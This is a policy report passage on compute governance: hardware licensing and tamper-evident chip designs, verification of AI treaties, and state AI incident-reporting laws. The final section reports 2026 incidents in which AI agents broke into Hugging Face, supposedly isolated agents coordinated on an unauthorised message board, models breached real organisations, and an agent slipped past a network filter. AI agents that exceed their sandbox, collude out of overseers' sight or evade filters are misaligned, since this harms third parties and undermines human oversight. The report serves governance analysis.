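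The counters are also a weak defence against a determined cheat. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Secure boot, a check that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, stops an ordinary owner from replacing it. But an attacker with physical access can disturb the chip's power supply during the check, which may cause an unprotected chip to accept unsigned firmware. Ansari judges that the approach suits domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers but is the weakest of the three main designs against an adversary.

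### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the licence check into a chip. Each copy, called a "security block", is a small circuit that also does an ordinary job the chip needs to function, such as addition or routing data.

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
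2. The owner sends the nonce to whoever authorises use, who signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and raises its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its ordinary job, and the chip's results become useless.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The nonce prevents an owner from using one licence twice. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>. The block stores no secret, so an attacker who takes it apart finds only a public key.

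Many defences fail if the attacker finds one hole. Here the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the normal circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

of the chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add protection against power disturbances and against attackers who learn from the circuit's electricity use. But the design has room for error. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, the same 0.5 percent would still pay for 1,000 blocks.

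Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A state with the chips in its laboratories would be harder to defend against, especially if it also took part in making them. To guard against unexpected weaknesses, Petrie would put several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into that block, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed to forge the next licence. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

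The scheme's weakest points are outside the chip. A thief with the signing key could unlock every chip that relies on it, and destroying all copies of the key would permanently disable those chips. Petrie suggests backups, separate keys for each batch of chips and a rule that several parties must sign together, though choosing those parties is a political question. Someone must also issue licences for as long as the chips run, because the chips would stop working if the licensing office closed.

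### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which leaves the AI chip largely unchanged and adds a second "guarantee processor" to do the checking. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It checks them against a set of rules and signs a statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing anything else about the model. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors.

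The rules are software, so people can change them. An update takes effect only if enough members of a chosen group sign it, and the group could be a few governments or just the chip's owner. This answers much of Collingridge's objection to early action, because engineers can build the hardware before knowing which rules it will enforce. Owners could otherwise avoid the rules by declining updates, so the design can also require a new licence every few months that names the oldest acceptable version of the software.

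Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best place for an outside team to put the guarantee processor. The card handles the traffic between servers, can read the AI chip's memory, and is replaceable, as Amazon has shown by installing its own. The processor could check the AI chip's reported work by repeating a small random sample of the calculations and comparing the results. It would need about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip to do this.

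Encrypting the data between chips uses computing power too. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, so encrypting all of that would use

$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

of its rated speed. Encrypting only the slower traffic to the wider network, about 128 gigabytes a second, would use 0.5 percent, and dedicated circuits could cut both figures. They guess that data-centre owners would accept 1 to 2 percent on their total costs in normal circumstances, and 5 percent if regulations required it.

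The enclosure is harder. One option is a wall containing a fine conductive mesh. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the secret keys. If the purpose is to restrict what the owner does in future, the circuit also has to destroy the chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. The wall also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

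Repairs are another difficulty. Suppose one enclosure holds a rack of 72 chips and each chip has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, an invented figure. The chance that none fails is 0.95<sup>72</sup>, or 2.5 percent, so someone would almost certainly want to open the enclosure within the year. Operators could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, but some network layouts work poorly with dead chips.

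If it worked, flexHEG would support the most trust of the three designs, because rivals could inspect its open-source processor and compare samples with the published plans. It also concentrates the risk, since anyone who defeats the enclosure controls everything in it. No processor could always tell harmful uses from legitimate ones. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

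### What engineers have built

According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated a flexHEG processor or a chip with Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack. Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced parts of the designs.

The mechanism closest to a prototype is an external device that tracks a chip's power use in fine detail. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they can only suggest what kind of work a chip is doing. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing signed records of how a developer trained a model. They rely on trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that such environments can protect model weights on current hardware, without special governance chips. In early 2025 Nvidia's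 trusted execution environment could not yet cover work spread across many servers, as frontier training is, and the company did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, to build the guarantee processor. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) shows how to extract its security core and build it into larger chips. It also covers what to do when a manufacturing process lacks the special memory in which the original stores its keys, as might well happen with the newest processes.

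Enclosures exist for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device has been broken.

The British research agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG studies. Petrie and Aarne think an independent programme to build a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts total 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of fitting the parts together. Even $100 million would buy only about 2,200 Blackwell chips, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than the cooperation of chip designers, who hold the plans and sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the full design will almost certainly miss that date.

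Petrie and colleagues expected export policy to create some of the demand. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required tight security at many foreign data centres from 2026, but it was abandoned. AI companies still have a commercial reason to protect their models from theft, and much of the same hardware would serve both purposes.

### Why evidence of tampering is the standard

No enclosure will keep out every attacker who owns the chip and has enough time. Ansari therefore asks what each kind of attacker could do.

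A company that wants to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can handle many of them. A well-funded criminal group could also disturb power supplies or work out a key from a circuit's electricity use. Against both, the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying.

A state can go much further by opening a chip and rewiring it with a focused ion beam, but doing that to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a weakness at the design stage or in the factory, which would affect every chip in the production run. To detect this, Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

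For states, then, Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave traces an inspector can find later, as with the seals on nuclear material. Random sampling makes this stronger than it sounds. Suppose that a state tampers with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If they recognise every altered chip, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

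If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips, their chance of detecting the tampering is still 78 percent. An owner who tampers with only ten chips has a 97 percent chance of escaping notice. That matters little if dangerous training takes thousands of chips, but it matters more as that number falls.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody inspects the chips and can respond, so it doesn't help with smuggled chips. It also cannot hold a government to a promise, because a government that no longer cares about getting caught can break the seals openly. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence enough for checking what chips have done, but where the aim is to guarantee what a chip will do, they want an enclosure that disables it if someone tampers with it. They estimate that seals and cameras could be in place within one to three years and would also work on chips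 that companies have already installed.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Most of these features would have to go into new chips, so a mandate would cover the world's compute only gradually. If total compute grows by a factor *G* each year and nobody retires a chip, the share sold since the mandate after *t* years is

$$\text{share} = 1 - G^{-t}$$

An older estimate, that the stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months, gives *G* = 2.3. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow at the same rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

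| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 1.5-fold (if growth slowed sharply) | 33% | 56% | 70% |

The bottom row matters because Petrie and Aarne doubt that the present pace can continue past 2030, when data centres would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

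A share of 94 percent would be reassuring if only the very largest training runs were dangerous. The remaining 6 percent is a bigger problem if a fixed capability is dangerous, because developers need fewer chips to reach it each year. Suppose a mandate starts at the end of 2027, and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 125 million H100-equivalents would then lack the feature. Suppose also that the dangerous capability takes 43,000 H100s for 90 days when the mandate starts, as in the earlier threshold example, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Three years later, it would take 1,600 H100s for the same period. The old chips could then support 27 times as many such training runs as when the mandate began, and one run would need only about one in 80,000 of them.

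Most old chips would be in the data centres of large companies, which could install new firmware, seals or network cards if a government required it. The worrying chips are those with unknown owners, and companies that upgrade may add to them by selling used chips. If chips last about five years, the period Petrie uses in his calculations, the last ones without the feature would wear out around the end of 2032.

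### Development time against the life of the chokepoint

Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop governance features, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would stop being useful at the frontier 2.7 to 3.9 years after that.

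| Estimate | Total time | Finished, if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

Ansari expects the window to close around 2032 if training across scattered sites matures and Chinese fabs catch up, and around 2036 if both happen slowly. These dates are scenarios, no more certain than the estimates for Chinese EUV machines. The slowest development would finish up to three years after the window closes in the 2032 scenario and about a year before it closes in the 2036 one.

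The deadline is less strict than this comparison implies, because a mandate is partly effective even if the chokepoint fails midway. Suppose chips with the feature go on sale in January 2030 and new chipmakers escape the mandate two years later. If the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of it would have the feature by then. If half of all new compute afterwards lacked the feature, the share would fall to 64 percent after one more year and 55 percent after two. Partial coverage would be a poor basis for a treaty that depends on complete coverage, but cooperative owners could still use the feature to prove what their chips had done.

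Developing these mechanisms also takes much less leverage than mandating them. A government can pay for prototypes and attack them in a laboratory without any power over TSMC or Nvidia, but it needs that power to make every buyer accept the result. Ansari recommends funding the research and warns against laws that assume the mechanisms already exist. Delay is a bigger problem for metering than for location checks, which a government could introduce within about a year. A government that began work on metering only after a crisis in 2030 might have nothing ready to mandate until 2034.

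## Feasibility studies of verifying an international agreement

A treaty limiting AI training in the next few years would have to work without chips that meter or license themselves, because nobody has built them. Several research groups have studied how well rival states could check each other with inspectors, cameras, sensors and records instead. They are fairly optimistic about checking chips whose location inspectors know, but much less so about chips a state has hidden.

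### Three ways to break a training limit

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, is based on the principle that chips must be monitored wherever there are enough of them to break an agreement. A state could cheat by running banned training on monitored chips, diverting new chips before they reach a monitored site, or using existing chips that it never declared.

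Inspectors who doubted what a monitored site was doing could have its power cut, and governments that lost track of new chips could halt production, because so few factories make them. There is no such fallback for hidden chips, because inspectors cannot cut power to a site they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training needs less compute.

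A comparison of eight published proposals for verifying AI agreements found that seven include on-site inspectors, but two have no way to find hidden chips. This gap matters less if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, because inspectors would then need to search only once, when the agreement starts. Chips that escaped that search would eventually wear out. Concentrated chipmaking therefore also helps with hidden chips, by stopping their number from growing.

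The comparison covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and how either would respond if it caught the other violating the agreement.

### Checking the chips that a state declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how to monitor activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. A state would declare its chips and how it used them. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work happened and followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the state had any undeclared chips. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so a regime is only about as good as that check.

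The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks alone: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews many of the same methods and estimates how long each would take to prepare. The table combines the two studies and adds inspections and satellite images.

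| Method | Needs the chipmaker? | Works on | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records made by the chip | Yes | Chips with sound security features | 2–5 years, including replacing old chips |
| Network taps | Only to read traffic between individual chips | Any chip, for traffic between servers | Perhaps 1–3 years |
| Power meters and other sensors | No | Any chip | Perhaps under 2 years, with unsolved problems |
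| Inspections, cameras and chip counts | No | Any chip | Under a year |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | No | Any chip | Little |
| Satellite images | No | Large sites | None |

Signed records would give inspectors the most information. For each job, the chip would certify which code and data the job used and which model it produced. Nvidia's existing trusted execution environments, called Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test that model without copying it, because the chip would run only a program that both sides had approved.

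Both states would have to trust the chip's designer and factory, which would be difficult for China if the chip is American. The security record is also poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

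Separate devices avoid the worst of this, because engineers can attach them to existing chips and build them in a supply chain that both sides have vetted. A network tap logs a random sample of the data passing between servers, which inspectors compare with the declared work. Inspectors use power sensors to estimate how much computing a site did, then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. They also re-run random pieces of those jobs on a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting state would supply and guard the cluster's machines, while the inspected state would control what information left the building.

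The weakness of sensors is precision. Suppose that inspectors can account for a site's computing to within 5 percent, an invented figure. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained remainder equals 500 chips. Over 90 days, at the 3×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second assumed earlier, those chips could do

$$500 \times 3\times10^{14} \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

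The gap across 100 such sites would be about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sensors could therefore support a ban on the very largest training runs, but not a much lower limit.

If a treaty were needed soon, Scher and Thiergart would rely partly on a cruder method, which is to limit the connections between chips. Operators would divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. A group could still answer users' text questions, but it could not exchange results quickly enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras in place without seeing any code. But the slow links might prevent legitimate work with images or video, and better methods for training across scattered chips would weaken the restriction.

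Whistleblowers are a separate source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. If each of 300 people on a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 78 percent. With 30 people, it would be 14 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and a government that vets and watches its staff could push it much lower. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do engineering work will shrink project teams, so whistleblowing may become less useful as models improve. *Article X*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, would have member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

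### What the United States and Russia accepted under START

The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons are the best evidence of how much verification rivals will tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. The two sides told each other where their weapons were, and New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Under the first treaty, American inspectors also kept a permanent post at the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk, and the other side had one at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart cite this gate monitoring as a precedent for checking every chip that enters or leaves a data centre.

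Under START, hosts accompanied the inspectors everywhere and could cover the warheads on a missile, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Counting chips and watching doors would therefore require little more of a government than START did. Reading the code of its best AI models would require far more, which is a reason to prefer checks such as the slow links.

According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral arms agreements relied on the two countries' own inspectors. Under the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would each run their own verification, and a joint body would pass everything it learned to both. Any member could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

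START did not depend on either side searching the other's country for small objects, because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large enough to watch by satellite, and each side agreed not to interfere with those satellites. Earlier talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests had run into trouble because seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. That summer the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them from outside, and left underground testing legal. An AI treaty might similarly end up covering only the training runs that are too large to hide.

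### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, chiefly by satellite. Below that size, detection gets worse quickly. If a state is hiding its sites, nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

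The figure for unhidden sites is based mainly on cooling equipment and a classifier test. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while smaller sites use the same kinds of equipment as ordinary businesses. In a test of an open-source data-centre classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, the classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

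Electricity records are of limited help in identifying large data centres, because factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw more than 10 megawatts around the clock. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and an inspectorate could plausibly work through a list of that length. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

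The range for hidden sites is much less certain. Its upper end comes partly from chip counts. Investigators would probably be unable to trace about a million chips, and no hidden cluster could be larger than that. According to the paper, the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information. That analysis shows that outsiders can detect sites of that size, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may be able to find them. Treaty negotiators should therefore treat these limits as provisional.

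The detection limit for unhidden sites also depends on power use rather than compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now would hold compute equal to about 41,000 H100s. If the smallest detectable site stayed at 10 megawatts, the compute that could escape notice would quadruple.

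For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. They add that over 80 percent of the power that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspecting every large data centre would mean entering many buildings with no AI chips, including some that hold government secrets.

### Thresholds in draft treaties

Four of the eight proposals limit training: the draft treaty on superintelligence, Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global compute regime, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last three columns of the table convert each ban into H100s, again at 3×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The conversion does not account for the efficiency lost in very large clusters.

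| Draft | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 430 | 4 days | 9 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | – | 4,300 | 39 days | 4 days |
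| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 430,000 | 11 years | 13 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 430,000 | 11 years | 13 months |

A ban on training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more looks verifiable today. A hidden site would need 100,000 H100s and more than a year to reach that total, which would give inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies time to notice. This protection is temporary because algorithms are improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train now would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over four years, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train it in 39 days.

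Searching for buildings could not enforce the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because 430 chips would be enough to break it. That draft depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are, so it extends monitoring to any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Its lower limit would stay relevant for longer as algorithms improve, but only if governments had good records of chips from the start.

### What has to exist before an agreement

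Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concludes that, with preparation, verifying an AI agreement could be about as hard as the verification that nuclear powers have already managed. It recommends developing secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware and setting up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

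Records of new chips are the most urgent part, because nobody can fully reconstruct them later. A register would list each chip's identity, owner and destination site. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in under a year. The million or so chips that investigators probably cannot trace are about 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same while the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be about 2.5 million untraced H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 6.3 million a year later. A register started while most chips still pass through a few packaging lines would remain useful for those chips afterwards.

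The next step is a baseline declaration, in which each state says how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them. Inspectors would check it by visiting declared sites and identifying a random sample of chips. A government can collect this information from companies on its own territory without a treaty, and could exchange it with rivals later. It could also make later inspections easier by following Scher and Thiergart's advice not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where it would not want a rival's inspectors.

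Recruiting and training inspectors takes longer than setting up a database. According to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, inspectors for the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher pay could solve part of the problem, since a hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,100 Blackwell chips. Chemical inspectors can still largely follow procedures written in 1997, but procedures for AI would need constant revision. Inspectors who leave the industry would find it harder to keep their skills current, so short secondments might work better than careers as inspectors. However, the chemical weapons agency loses expertise because it limits its inspectors to seven years.

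Other parts can wait. Negotiators should choose the threshold last, since any number they picked now would go out of date. Satellites already monitor large sites, and companies could install cameras, power meters and slower network links after governments had agreed. But work on anything that engineers have yet to invent or make trustworthy can't wait. A cluster that both Washington and Beijing trusted might take years of joint work, and so might chips that can run models but not train them. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but will probably never trust the same chips. If that is right, a plan that begins with inspectors and door cameras is safer than one that waits for shared hardware.

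There have been few trials. The British government's AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using Confidential Computing on existing chips. The pilot tested one check between cooperative partners, and the same chips might not withstand attacks by a hostile state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for audits of AI developers, on which the top level is not yet feasible. Audits at that level would use surprise visits and take chips apart to catch active deception.

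Export enforcement may offer the most realistic way to practise verification. IAPS proposes that auditors inspect data centres by live video, directing the person with the camera, and suggests that governments could use these inspections to test methods that a later AI agreement would need. Rival governments do not appear to have tried even remote inspections on each other. American, Chinese and other researchers have started to plan for verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check. Officials have made less progress. In mid-November 2026, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which would need no inspectors, was not yet working.

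## The record of reporting laws

A government does not need a treaty to require domestic companies to report what they are building. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required companies in the United States to report large training runs and clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. BIS proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

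Congress had never voted for the reporting duty, so a new president could end it by revoking the order. The order's definition of a covered model has lasted longer. It set the threshold at computing power "greater than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations", and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law eight months after the revocation, uses the same words. So does New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. The duty to report clusters has not been replaced. Neither state makes companies report how many chips they have or where the chips are, which inspectors would need for a baseline declaration.

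### Who reports what, and how fast

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Four kinds of event qualify:

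- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
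- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced it with a version whose definitions match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after a developer has grounds to reasonably believe one has happened. Large developers must also file a statement every two years that names their main owners, and may not operate a frontier model in the state without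 one.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says closely tracks the other two. Its main addition is an annual audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that from January 2028, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine a large developer's risks and safeguards, and the developer must publish a summary.

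The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Companies have two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm.

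| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | $3 million |
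| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Illinois deadlines come from Tech Jacks Solutions, and the fine comes from Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Both described the bill as the legislature passed it.

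California's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. The EU's maximum is €15 million for a company with €500 million in revenue and €600 million for one with €20 billion. California and New York fine only large developers for failing to report, so a smaller company that trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

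### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

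New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 20 July, would have run out on 23 July, the European code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's fifteen-day deadline on 4 August. None of them could have led to a warning before Hugging Face noticed, because each starts when the developer finds out, so faster reporting laws would help later victims more than the first.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to report at all. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents' message board was a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke it, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could honestly answer each question either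 way. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also reports that SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents and that advocates of regulation want it lowered to cover the hackings. The RAISE Act would have left the same doubt because it covers the same four kinds of incident.

The European code fits the case best, because it treats cyberattacks as a kind of serious breach. But if the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that it was not yet on the European market.

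Other disclosures in 2026 were slower. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic revealed its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Yet OpenAI reported within five days that an agent had slipped past a network filter on 20 September. No reporting law had changed by then, and close scrutiny from senators and journalists probably hurried the company more than SB 53 did.

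### Counting the reports and checking them

Nobody has published a count of the reports filed under any of these laws. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but gives no totals. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one about the summer's break-ins.

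The summaries may reveal little, because they must be anonymous and so few companies train frontier models that a detailed account of one incident would identify its developer. A total of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that companies failed to report one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

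SB 53 gives whistleblowers substantial protection. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider list of incidents, which includes a theft of weights that damages only property and is not limited to models above the compute threshold. But they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who saw a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois also protects employees who report safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, while the RAISE Act has no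 whistleblower section.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the light approach as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later rules can draw on. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it works only if the evidence arrives, and the report itself recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

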